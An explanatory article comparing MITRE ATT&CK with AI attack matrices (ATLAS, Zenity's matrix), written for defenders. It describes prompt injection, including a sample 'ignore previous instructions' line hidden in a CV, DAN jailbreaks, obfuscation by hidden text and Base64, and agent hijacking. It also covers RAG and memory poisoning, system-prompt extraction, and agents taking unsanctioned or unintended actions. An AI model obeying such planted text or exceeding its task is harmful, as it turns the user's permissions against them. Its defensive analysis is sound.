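# Attack matrices for generative AI and how they differ from those for conventional IT

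## What is an attack matrix, and how do defenders use one?

An attack matrix is a table of what attackers do to computer systems. Each column is a tactic, an immediate goal such as getting into a network or stealing data. The cells under it are techniques, the methods attackers use to reach that goal. Security teams go through the table technique by technique to check what they have in place to prevent or detect each one.

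The best-known attack matrix is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains for conventional IT. It has separate versions for enterprise networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, and "ATT&CK" alone usually means the enterprise version. Two newer matrices cover AI. MITRE modelled its ATLAS matrix on ATT&CK, and the security company Zenity started the open-source AI Agents Attack Matrix in 2024 as the GenAI Attacks Matrix.

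### One technique, from goal to countermeasure

Suppose an attacker wants a first foothold in a company's network. ATT&CK calls that goal the tactic Initial Access. One technique for it is phishing, which MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) defines as social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) by electronic message. Phishing has four sub-techniques, or more specific forms. One is Spearphishing Attachment, an email aimed at a particular person, company or industry, with a malicious file attached. In the project's design document, *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018), Strom, Applebaum and colleagues call the tactic the "why" of an action and the technique the "how".

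The level below the sub-technique is the procedure, the exact way an attacker carried it out. MITRE's *Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment* (2020) lists about 150 reported uses, starting with the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid by Sandworm Team, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes the procedure. The attackers forged sender addresses so that their emails seemed to come from the Ukrainian energy ministry or parliament. One attachment, from March 2015, was an Excel workbook. If the recipient allowed its macros (small programs inside the document) to run, they could install BlackEnergy, malware that gave the attackers remote access. On 23 December 2015 the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours.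 MITRE records the phishing emails as the way in. The Idaho analysts call them only a likely way in, because they also found traces of other backdoors.

A mitigation is a measure that prevents a technique or limits its effect. MITRE attaches seven to Spearphishing Attachment, and they fit the Ukrainian procedure unevenly:

- Email authentication checks whether a message really comes from the domain it claims, so it bears directly on the forged addresses.
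- Blocking attachment types that nobody needs to send by email, such as .exe and .scr files, would have let an Excel workbook through.
- Antivirus software can quarantine a suspicious file if it recognises the file. In an earlier campaign, in May 2014, attackers sent one of the utilities a program disguised as a Word document. According to Idaho National Laboratory, 16 of 52 antivirus products detected it, and the infection happened anyway.
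- The remaining four are scanning at the network's edge, auditing of attachments and file transfers, limits on which accounts may open or run files, and training for users.

Since some emails will get past all of these, MITRE also gives each technique a detection strategy, which describes how to notice it from logs and other records. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), these strategies replaced the older detection notes in October 2025. Each strategy contains analytics, which are more concrete rules for a given operating system. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Spearphishing Attachment across OS Platforms* (2025) has one analytic each for Windows, Linux and macOS.

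The Windows analytic links four events. An email with an attachment arrives from a suspicious sender, and a file then appears on the disk. Next, an Office program starts a program it seldom has reason to start, such as PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Finally, the machine opens a connection to the outside. Each of these events is common in an office, but the full sequence within a short time deserves attention. The defender decides how short that time should be and which file types and pairs of programs to watch, because these differ between organisations.

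### Why list behaviour and not malicious files?

The Windows analytic detects behaviour and uses no details of the particular workbook that arrived in Ukraine, so it would be equally effective on a file nobody had seen before. This focus on behaviour reflects the reason MITRE built ATT&CK.

In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX inside a live part of its own corporate network. According to Strom and colleagues, one team periodically imitated known attackers there while another looked for them in the recorded data. Both teams assumed that the intruder had already got in. Success meant detecting behaviour that real attackers had shown, so both teams needed the same catalogue of that behaviour, one to write its scenarios and the other to measure its progress. MITRE drew up the first version of the catalogue in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May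 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

The general argument for focusing on behaviour appeared in the same year as that first version. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army, with long appendices of technical indicators. In *The Pyramid of Pain*, David Bianco (2013) complained that almost nobody was using these indicators well. Defenders had focused on the list of domain names and mostly ignored the pages on how the group's tools behaved. Bianco ranked the kinds of indicator by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can recognise and block each one.

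| Level, from the bottom up | What the defender recognises | What the attacker has to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The digital fingerprint of one exact file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | A network address that the attack uses | Switch to another, with very little effort |
| Domain names | A registered name, such as evil.net | Register and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
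| Network and host artefacts | Traces that a tool leaves, such as an oddly spelled label in its web requests | Find out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
| Tools | A program, even after moderate changes | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The behaviour itself | Learn a new way of working, or give up |

Signatures, the patterns security products use to recognise known malicious files and tools, belong to the lower and middle levels, while ATT&CK catalogues the top level. In the Ukrainian case, blocking the hash of the Excel workbook would have delayed the attackers by only a few seconds. Reliably catching any Office document that starts a command tool would have forced them to find another way in.

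Bianco bases the pyramid on experience rather than measurement, so it is best read as a ranking of how much difficulty each level causes attackers, not as an estimate of that difficulty. It also leaves out how hard each level is for defenders to use. A hash match almost never raises a false alarm. Behaviour is much more ambiguous, because staff and administrators do many of the same things as intruders. Once inside the Ukrainian networks, the attackers moved around with valid accounts, and a login with a stolen password looks much like a legitimate one. MITRE's own staff acknowledged the problem when Nickels and Pennington (2019) presented the pyramid alongside ATT&CK on a slide headed "The Difficult Task of Detecting TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures).

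### A vocabulary, not a timeline

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the tactics in ATT&CK have no order and that one intrusion may not involve all of them. Newcomers can easily mistake the tactics for the stages of an attack, because the matrix lists them in columns that run roughly from preparation on the left to damage on the right. By contrast, the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven successive stages, on the theory that a defender who stops any one of them stops the whole attack.

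Real attacks show why MITRE left the order out. The attackers in Ukraine needed initial access twice. They first got into the office networks, probably by phishing, and stole credentials there. They later used those credentials to enter the control network through the grid operators' remote-access connection. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri, 2023) maps WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, to eight tactics, and Initial Access is not among them. One of WannaCry's techniques, Create or Modify System Process, appears under two tactics because an attacker can use it both to survive a restart and to gain higher privileges.

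The matrix provides a shared set of names, so an analyst in one company can describe an attack and someone in another can look up what to do about it. Analysts still have to judge which names apply. For the Ukrainian attack, Idaho National Laboratory identified 21 techniques, including the phishing emails, all from the industrial version of ATT&CK. MITRE's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) lists 17 entries from the enterprise version, including the phishing emails, and another 20 from the industrial version. Neither mapping is wrong, but the difference matters when comparing organisations by number of techniques, because the count depends on who did the mapping.

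The vocabulary has grown a good deal since 2015. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of the enterprise matrix, released on 13 October 2026, contains:

- 15 tactics
- 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques
- 44 mitigations
- 703 detection strategies, with 1,770 analytics between them

Version 19, only half a year older, had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. Some of the new entries concern AI. MITRE also changes the columns. In April 2026, it split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, April *Updates*, 2026).

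MITRE fills the table mainly from public reports of real incidents. It also accepts published research on new techniques if they resemble what attackers already do, because such techniques tend to appear in real attacks soon afterwards. This keeps speculation out, but it also means that a method nobody has reported may well be missing. Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software.

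### What defenders do with it

The first use is threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. A team at an electricity company might identify the groups that have attacked other electricity companies, collect the techniques that MITRE records for each, and look for the ones that recur. The team can then use the matrix to assess how well it would defend against a particular group.

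Identifying an attacker from the techniques used is much less reliable. Al-Sada and colleagues call an attacker's sequence of techniques a fingerprint that makes the attacker identifiable to some extent. Strom and colleagues advise against naming a culprit from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. Their caution seems right, at least for common techniques such as Spearphishing Attachment, which has about 150 reported uses.

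Once a team has a threat model, it compares MITRE's suggested mitigations for each technique that matters with what it already has, to see where to spend money. MITRE lists only 44 mitigations for more than 700 techniques and sub-techniques, so one measure often helps against many of them. MITRE keeps the entries general and recommends no products, so the team must still decide what "user training" or "software configuration" means in practice. Many organisations must also satisfy an auditor who works from a different list. For them, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE founded with industry partners, links techniques to catalogues of security controls. The Center's *T1566.001 Spearphishing Attachment*, for example, connects that sub-technique to requirements in a catalogue for the financial sector. For some techniques, MITRE lists no mitigation, to indicate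 that prevention may be impossible.

Where prevention fails, a team has to write detections. The analytics in ATT&CK give it a starting point and identify the logs it needs. It is often more practical to start with the logs the team already collects and use the same data to work out which techniques it could detect.

Defenders may not want an alert every time they see a technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the system they have entered, and support staff run it every day to fix connections. Alerting on every use would overwhelm analysts, so it may be enough to log each use for later reference. But an intruder can get the same information from a different command in PowerShell, and a team that logs only ipconfig will miss it. More generally, a detection often catches only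 one of a technique's procedures, while the matrix has a single cell for all of them.

The fourth use, and the original one, is emulation, which means carrying out known techniques against one's own systems to see whether the defences work. It differs from red teaming, in which testers think like an attacker but don't imitate a particular one. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, which describes how that MITRE foundation ran such exercises to evaluate security products, gives two rules. Testers run techniques in a realistic sequence, since no attacker uses one in isolation, and they carry out the same technique by several procedures.

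Coverage is the share of techniques for which a defender has a working mitigation or detection. Strom and colleagues, who built the matrix, call full coverage unrealistic. They say the same about covering every procedure for a single technique, since nobody can know them all in advance. All four uses still tempt people to fill in the whole table, and coverage is an attractive number to show a board.

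### Terms from generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Its best-known form is the language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

A prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to. In a finished product, the software usually puts the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's message and often other material, and joins them into a single text.

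Much of that further material comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt so the model can answer from them. A company might use RAG to let staff ask about internal policies that the model never saw in training.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, files or a program that runs code. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes these systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect the real world. It separates the security problems agents share with all software, such as weak login checks, from those that arise when a model's output controls other software.

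The attack that comes up most often against all of these is prompt injection, in which a model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. According to NIST's glossary entry *prompt injection*, the weakness comes from combining untrusted input in the same prompt with text from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model. An early example is "DAN", a family of prompts in which users told ChatGPT to play a character that could do anything it wanted. According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, OpenAI kept updating the model to block these prompts, and users kept rewriting them, through at least twelve versions.

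In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page, a PDF or an email, and so needs no access to the chat window. An innocent user sets off the attack by asking for a summary. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* gives an example from NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, in which an email instructs the model to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. An agent with access to the mailbox could carry out that instruction, though a model that can only write text could do little with it. Each email the agent sent might attack the next recipient in the same way.

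OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, puts prompt injection first in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that "excessive agency" is third, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

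## Why might a matrix built for conventional IT miss attacks on generative AI?

ATT&CK's older categories describe what intruders do with files, accounts, programs and network connections. An attack on a language model may leave few unusual traces in any of these. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) make MITRE's case for a separate matrix in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They write that traditional security models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that come with AI. Five arguments support that view, some much better than others. Because MITRE has begun adding AI techniques to ATT&CK itself, this section judges each argument by what a defender with only the older categories would see and miss.

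### Instructions and data in one stream

Programs send commands to databases in SQL. Some websites build these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and the attacker may be able to read or change every record. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The structure of the command is already fixed by then, so the text cannot change it.

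Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, drew the parallel at once (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

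The agency now warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, calls the comparison dangerous because it can undermine mitigations. A recruitment system might tell a model to score a candidate's CV and then add the CV to the same prompt. The candidate could hide a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The prompt has no protected blank that would keep the CV's text from being treated as instructions. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes, and predicts what comes next.

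| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | SQL code | Ordinary or disguised text, an image or a sound recording |
| What carries it out | The database engine | The language model |
| Underlying weakness | No separation between code and data | No separation between instructions and other input |
| Same input, same result? | Yes | Not always |
| What the attacker can reach | Usually the database | Whatever the application has permission to use |
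| Complete fix | Parameterised queries | None known |

The fix works for SQL because its strict grammar lets the database tell a command from the data inside it. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), natural language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. There is also no simple patch, because a patch normally leaves useful functions alone and this fault comes from one. People want an assistant that can read a colleague's email and carry out the requests in it.

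Developers can still make attacks harder by training a model to give their instructions priority, marking outside text as data, or scanning it for suspicious content. These measures reduce the risk by varying amounts, but David C describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way internally, unless something enforces a separation. The proof doesn't settle how rare successful attacks could become, or how well other software could contain them.

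A "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so recommends that developers limit the damage a confused model can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no tools that its developers wouldn't give to a stranger.

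A defender using ATT&CK's older categories would probably file the CV attack under Exploit Public-Facing Application, along with SQL injection. MITRE's mitigations for that technique include updating software and scanning for vulnerabilities. But no update removes the weakness, and an ordinary scanner would find nothing wrong because the software is working as its developers intended. The defender would see an uploaded document and a high score. The old entry would lead the defender to the wrong remedy, which is a strong argument for adding a new one.

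### Ordinary language as the payload

The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm. In the Ukrainian attack it was malware, which security products could at least try to recognise, whereas in the CV it is a sentence. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that attackers have endless ways to rephrase it. Brodt and colleagues list other ways to disguise it, such as matching the text's colour to the page, using characters that the model reads but the screen doesn't show, and encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits.

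Signatures work poorly against these attacks. ATT&CK catalogues behaviour instead, but its older analytics look for that behaviour in the operating system. For example, the Windows analytic for Spearphishing Attachment requires a file on the disk and an Office program that starts another program. An attack email written for a company's AI assistant can work without either. MITRE also defines phishing as a way of tricking people, and in this attack the employee may never open the message.

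Whether a conventional matrix helps the defender depends on what the attacker gets the model to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. ATT&CK is useful from the download onwards, because the malware must still arrive and run, though the defender might stop it without learning why the agent downloaded it. If the email only makes the agent put a false payment deadline in a summary, there is no malware, and the conventional categories give the defender little to look for.

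### Valid permissions and normal logs

An agent usually works through its user's account or one of its own, with permissions someone has deliberately granted. An attacker who controls the agent can use all of those permissions. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents in supercomputing centres, defines an agent as hijacked when content it encounters during ordinary work causes it to act outside its task, even though the account permits every action.

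Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. An attacker has planted instructions in the job's log that lead the agent to read files from project B, which the researcher is also allowed to open. The attacker has not stolen a password or gained higher privileges, and the operating system might record only permitted activity. The agent has gone beyond its task, but the access controls define only what the account is allowed to do.

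The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem. A company gives an AI purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent, which delays detection.

ATT&CK covers the misuse of legitimate access under a technique called Valid Accounts. Such misuse is hard to detect even in conventional attacks, but a thief with a stolen password often leaves some sign of the theft or logs in from an unfamiliar machine. A hijacked AI agent is harder to detect because it runs where it normally does, in a session that the user started.

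*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), also on supercomputing, goes further but overgeneralises when it says that traditional anomaly detection fails against such an agent. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent instead reads SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines, and contacts an outside server. A defender with ordinary logs might find those two events suspicious, but the logs don't contain the user's request, so the defender can't tell whether the user wanted the agent to do this.

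Li and colleagues collected the missing records at Uber. Their software reads the files that coding agents keep on employees' computers and reconstructs each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and the tools it called. Over ten months its use grew to more than 7,200 machines. Hijacked agents can therefore be detected in principle, and better logging is part of the solution. But ATT&CK's older detection strategies rely mainly on records of processes, files, logins and network traffic, which don't include the prompt.

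### An attack that works only sometimes

An agent can act differently when given the same prompt twice. The allied agencies attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the agent's environment. By contrast, Brodt and colleagues class SQL injection and other code injections as deterministic, meaning the same input produces the same result.

Suppose a malicious email succeeds once in every 20 attempts. A defender who replays it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and may dismiss it as a false alarm. An attacker who sends it 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). For the same reason, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest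 repeated runs to estimate it. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security teams can give only statistical assurances about AI.

An attack on generative AI can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, but this is a weak reason for a separate matrix. Conventional attacks often fail too, since most phishing depends on somebody opening a message, and a matrix cell names a method without giving its odds of success. The variation matters a great deal for testing, because it would be a mistake to mark a cell as covered after a single test.

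Unreliability can even help the defender. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal early attempts. To benefit, a team must log those failures and know that they may be signs of prompt injection rather than software faults.

### The model and its training data as targets

Attackers may also want to corrupt or copy the model. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code for AI partly by the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change what a model learns. An earlier NCSC blog cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that attackers could poison extremely large models by accessing only a very small part of their training data.

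Much of the data used to train generative AI comes from the public internet. An attacker who controls a web page can change it and wait for developers to collect it. The developer's security team has no intrusion to detect, because the attacker never enters its network. The UK code warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ATT&CK would help if the attacker broke into the developer's servers and altered the data there, but much less if they changed a page on somebody else's website.

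Attackers can also copy a model by conventional or new methods. Stealing the file that holds its weights, the numbers set during training, is ordinary data theft, which ATT&CK has long covered. In model extraction, the attacker instead sends the model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. A defender with only the older categories might notice heavy traffic from one customer but would have no reason to suspect theft. The UK code recommends limiting how fast customers can query a model, which slows this kind of copying.

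The argument that a conventional matrix can miss attacks on generative AI matters most to companies that train models, since many others rent a model and hold neither its weights nor its training data. It is persuasive for developers because some of these attacks never involve the systems that ATT&CK describes. But a specialised matrix such as ATLAS can also have gaps. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) identified five kinds of attack that ATLAS did not list at the time, including prompt stealing and attempts to infer personal attributes from a model.

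### The case for keeping AI within conventional security

The allied guidance of May 2026 gives the opposing view that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". They run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats. The agencies want organisations to handle agent security within their existing frameworks, not as a separate discipline. The UK code likewise treats AI security as a subset of cyber security, though it sets out requirements specific to AI.

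ATT&CK, a matrix built for conventional IT, already covers much of what attackers do to AI systems. It has Unsecured Credentials for access keys left in files, Exploit Public-Facing Application for vulnerable servers on the internet, and Supply Chain Compromise for software packages that an attacker has altered. *InferD* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, made to look like AI infrastructure. The honeypot captured an attempt to harvest credentials through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models. *OllamaDrama* (2026), on another honeypot, lists reconnaissance, attacks on logins and system exploitation among the threats to AI, alongside attacks specific to language models. At Uber, monitoring software found hundreds of credentials that had leaked outside the company's network by accident, a problem much older than AI agents.

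Honeypots, which are decoy servers on the open internet, attract people and programs looking for exposed machines. They are less likely to attract an indirect prompt injection attack that depends on a real employee asking an assistant to read a real mailbox. So honeypots can show that conventional attacks on AI infrastructure happen, but not that indirect prompt injection is rare.

Attackers can also exploit old weaknesses through a model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot that turns users' requests into SQL. An attacker can ask for something harmful in plain English and the model writes the SQL, so a filter that checks the user's message for SQL code would find none. But the chatbot also had permission to open every table and run any kind of command. Narrower permissions, a remedy defenders knew long before language models, would have limited the damage.

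National agencies continue to recommend such measures. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC called for human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment. After advanced models took unsanctioned actions on the internet, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that established security fundamentals remained essential and that detection after the fact would not be enough.

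The older categories are still not sufficient. Narrow permissions reduce the harm from prompt injection, but a defender has to know that an email can redirect an agent in order to decide which permissions are too broad. The allied agencies object to a separate security discipline, but they accept the need for a second matrix in their detailed advice. They recommend ATT&CK for threat modelling before an organisation introduces agents, and ATLAS when it deploys them.

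MITRE already keeps separate versions of ATT&CK for phones and industrial control systems, even though these are also IT systems, so a separate matrix for AI has precedent. But a single attack may cross from one matrix to another, and MITRE needed both the enterprise and industrial versions to record the Ukrainian attack. A team that uses only ATLAS may follow a malicious prompt as far as the agent and miss what happens on the server. If it uses only ATT&CK, it may investigate the server and never look at the prompt.

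## Which matrices cover generative AI, and what evidence do they accept?

ATLAS and Zenity's AI Agents Attack Matrix are the two main attack matrices for generative AI. They share many techniques because each has borrowed from the other, but they began with different aims. ATLAS grew out of research on attacks against machine learning in general, while Zenity's matrix started from attacks on a single product, Microsoft's Copilot. An entry in ATT&CK usually means that an attacker has used the technique against somebody, but an AI matrix may include a technique that a researcher has only shown to be possible.

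### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. In a classic example, an attacker alters an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a model misclassifies it.

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Each case study breaks down one attack into the techniques it used. MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, so an analyst who knew one matrix could navigate the other.

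ATLAS added entries about large language models (LLMs) later. In the data file that MITRE (2026) released in July, the oldest of these are dated 25 October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. They include LLM Prompt Injection and LLM Jailbreak. Another, originally called LLM Plugin Compromise, covered attackers who misuse a chatbot's add-ons. MITRE renamed it AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025 because agents had become the main concern.

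MITRE also began to rely more on industry. In 2024 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense started the Secure AI project, in which member companies help to extend ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 participants in the phase that ended in April 2026, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. They say the project helped to update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit material and produced the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing a new incident quickly.

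During the same phase, MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases, whereas it lists updates in only three months of 2024. Defenders hear of new techniques sooner, but mappings and coverage figures also go out of date sooner.

### A matrix built from attacks on Copilot

In the summer of 2024, Michael Bargury and colleagues at Zenity gave talks at the Black Hat security conference on how attackers could use Microsoft 365 Copilot against a company. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In one attack, an outsider with no account at the company manipulates Copilot so that, when an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, it gives the outsider's own details and cites a file that looks legitimate. The employee then pays the outsider instead of the supplier.

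Zenity Labs' *TTPs.ai for GenAI-Targeted Attacks* describes a practical problem the team faced after the talks. Security staff understood the risk but did not know what to do about it. Microsoft first responded by blocking the specific prompts the researchers had used, which they thought did little good because other prompts were easy to find.

A blocked prompt belongs at the bottom of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, beside the hash of a malicious file. The account of Microsoft's response comes from Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents and so has an interest in showing that vendors' own measures are inadequate. But David C of the NCSC, who sells no such product, also considers phrase filters easy to get around.

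Zenity copied an approach that had worked against malware. Products that protect laptops and servers had come to rely less on signatures and to watch for suspicious behaviour. The team wanted a similar description of how an assistant, an agent and their users behave during an attack. It published the GenAI Attacks Matrix in October 2024 as an open-source project, modelled on ATT&CK and ATLAS, and invited others to add to it.

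Zenity Labs had three threat models in mind:

- **A malicious or curious insider.** An employee might ask the company's assistant about colleagues' salaries, for example, and get an answer because somebody stored the spreadsheet in the wrong folder.
- **A malicious external attacker.** The bank-details attack belongs here.
- **A confused AI that does the wrong thing.** Nobody needs to have attacked it.

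The last of these is unusual in an attack matrix, which normally describes what an adversary does. ATLAS, for instance, has a technique called Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to delete files. If the agent deletes the same files because it misunderstood its user, the technique doesn't apply because there is no attacker. But similar mitigations can address both cases. For example, denying an agent permission to delete files prevents both kinds of deletion. Zenity's wider scope therefore makes practical sense, although it stretches the meaning of "attack".

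By autumn 2025, Zenity was calling its project the AI Agents Attack Matrix. The new name reflects a change in the products as well as the matrix. Assistants that had mainly answered questions were gaining tools that let them take actions.

InjectLab (2025) is a smaller matrix that covers only attacks on language models. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks against agents. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, rather than arranging them in a table of tactics and techniques. NIST based it on published research, conversations with experts and its own work.

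### How Zenity's techniques entered ATLAS

Zenity built its matrix on top of ATLAS, and MITRE soon began adding material from Zenity's matrix to ATLAS. The first additions, in March 2025, included eight techniques and four sub-techniques, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE also added the bank-details attack as a case study, and the new techniques were mostly steps in that attack. Several concern retrieval-augmented generation, such as finding out which documents a system searches and planting a false one among them.

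The second transfer followed in autumn 2025, with what Zenity calls the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. One is planting instructions in a model's memory so that they carry over into later chats. Another is finding passwords and access keys in an agent's configuration. Zenity contributed again to the first ATLAS update of 2026.

Because of this exchange, the two matrices are a poor check on each other. When the same technique appears in both, the two entries go back to the same research by Zenity, so they are not independent confirmation from two organisations.

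ATLAS has grown quickly since then. Most of the figures below come from MITRE's release notes and data files. The November 2025 figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 |

An archived copy in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) shows that the total had already reached 101 in May 2026. MITRE took more than four years to add 36 techniques to the original 30, then about eight months to add another 35.

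These totals don't measure how many new kinds of attack people have invented. Between May and July 2026, MITRE added three techniques, but the number of techniques stayed the same because it also merged some older entries. Publish Poisoned Datasets, for example, was a technique in May and a sub-technique by July. Some entries are old methods in a new setting. MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to, and 32 of the 101 carry only the label for enterprise IT. One of these, also listed in ATT&CK, is OS Credential Dumping, in which an attacker extracts passwords from a computer's operating system.

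### What counts as evidence

ATT&CK has the strictest evidence requirement, with a narrow exception for published research. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". In October 2026, for example, MITRE added campaigns against American water utilities.

Zenity Labs says that its matrix documents security research rather than observed adversary behaviour, and calls this an important distinction from ATT&CK. The team argued that companies were adopting AI so fast that defenders needed to address the threats well before anyone saw them in use.

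The Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* gives the usual description, that ATLAS draws on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. For years, readers had to work out from the case studies which of the two lay behind a technique. In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity grade to the data for every technique. Academic results are enough for the lowest of the three grades.

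| Grade | Evidence that the technique works | Example | Techniques in July 2026 | Of these, specific to generative AI or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Research or an academic setting | Extract LLM System Prompt | 5 | 2 |
| Demonstrated | A red-team exercise, or a demonstration on a realistic AI system | RAG Poisoning | 51 | 25 |
| Realized | Use by an attacker in a real incident | LLM Jailbreak | 45 | 7 |

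Extract LLM System Prompt means getting a model to reveal its developer's standing instructions, which may be valuable in themselves or help the attacker plan another attack. RAG Poisoning means planting malicious content among the documents a model searches, as in the bank-details attack. LLM Jailbreak means getting a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold, as users did with the DAN prompts.

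The last column of the table counts the techniques that MITRE labels as applying only to generative AI, agents or both. Attackers have used 7 of these 34 techniques in recorded incidents, or about a fifth, compared with 38 of the other 67, or more than half. Those 67 include conventional methods and attacks on older kinds of AI. The part of ATLAS specific to generative AI therefore relies much more on demonstrations than the matrix as a whole does.

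A single incident is enough for a technique to be graded "realized", so the grade doesn't measure how common the technique is. ATT&CK gives a better idea of this because it lists each technique's reported uses.

A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different grades. MITRE grades LLM Prompt Injection and its direct form as realized, but the indirect form only as demonstrated. A defender who read only the main entry might conclude that MITRE had recorded real attacks of both kinds.

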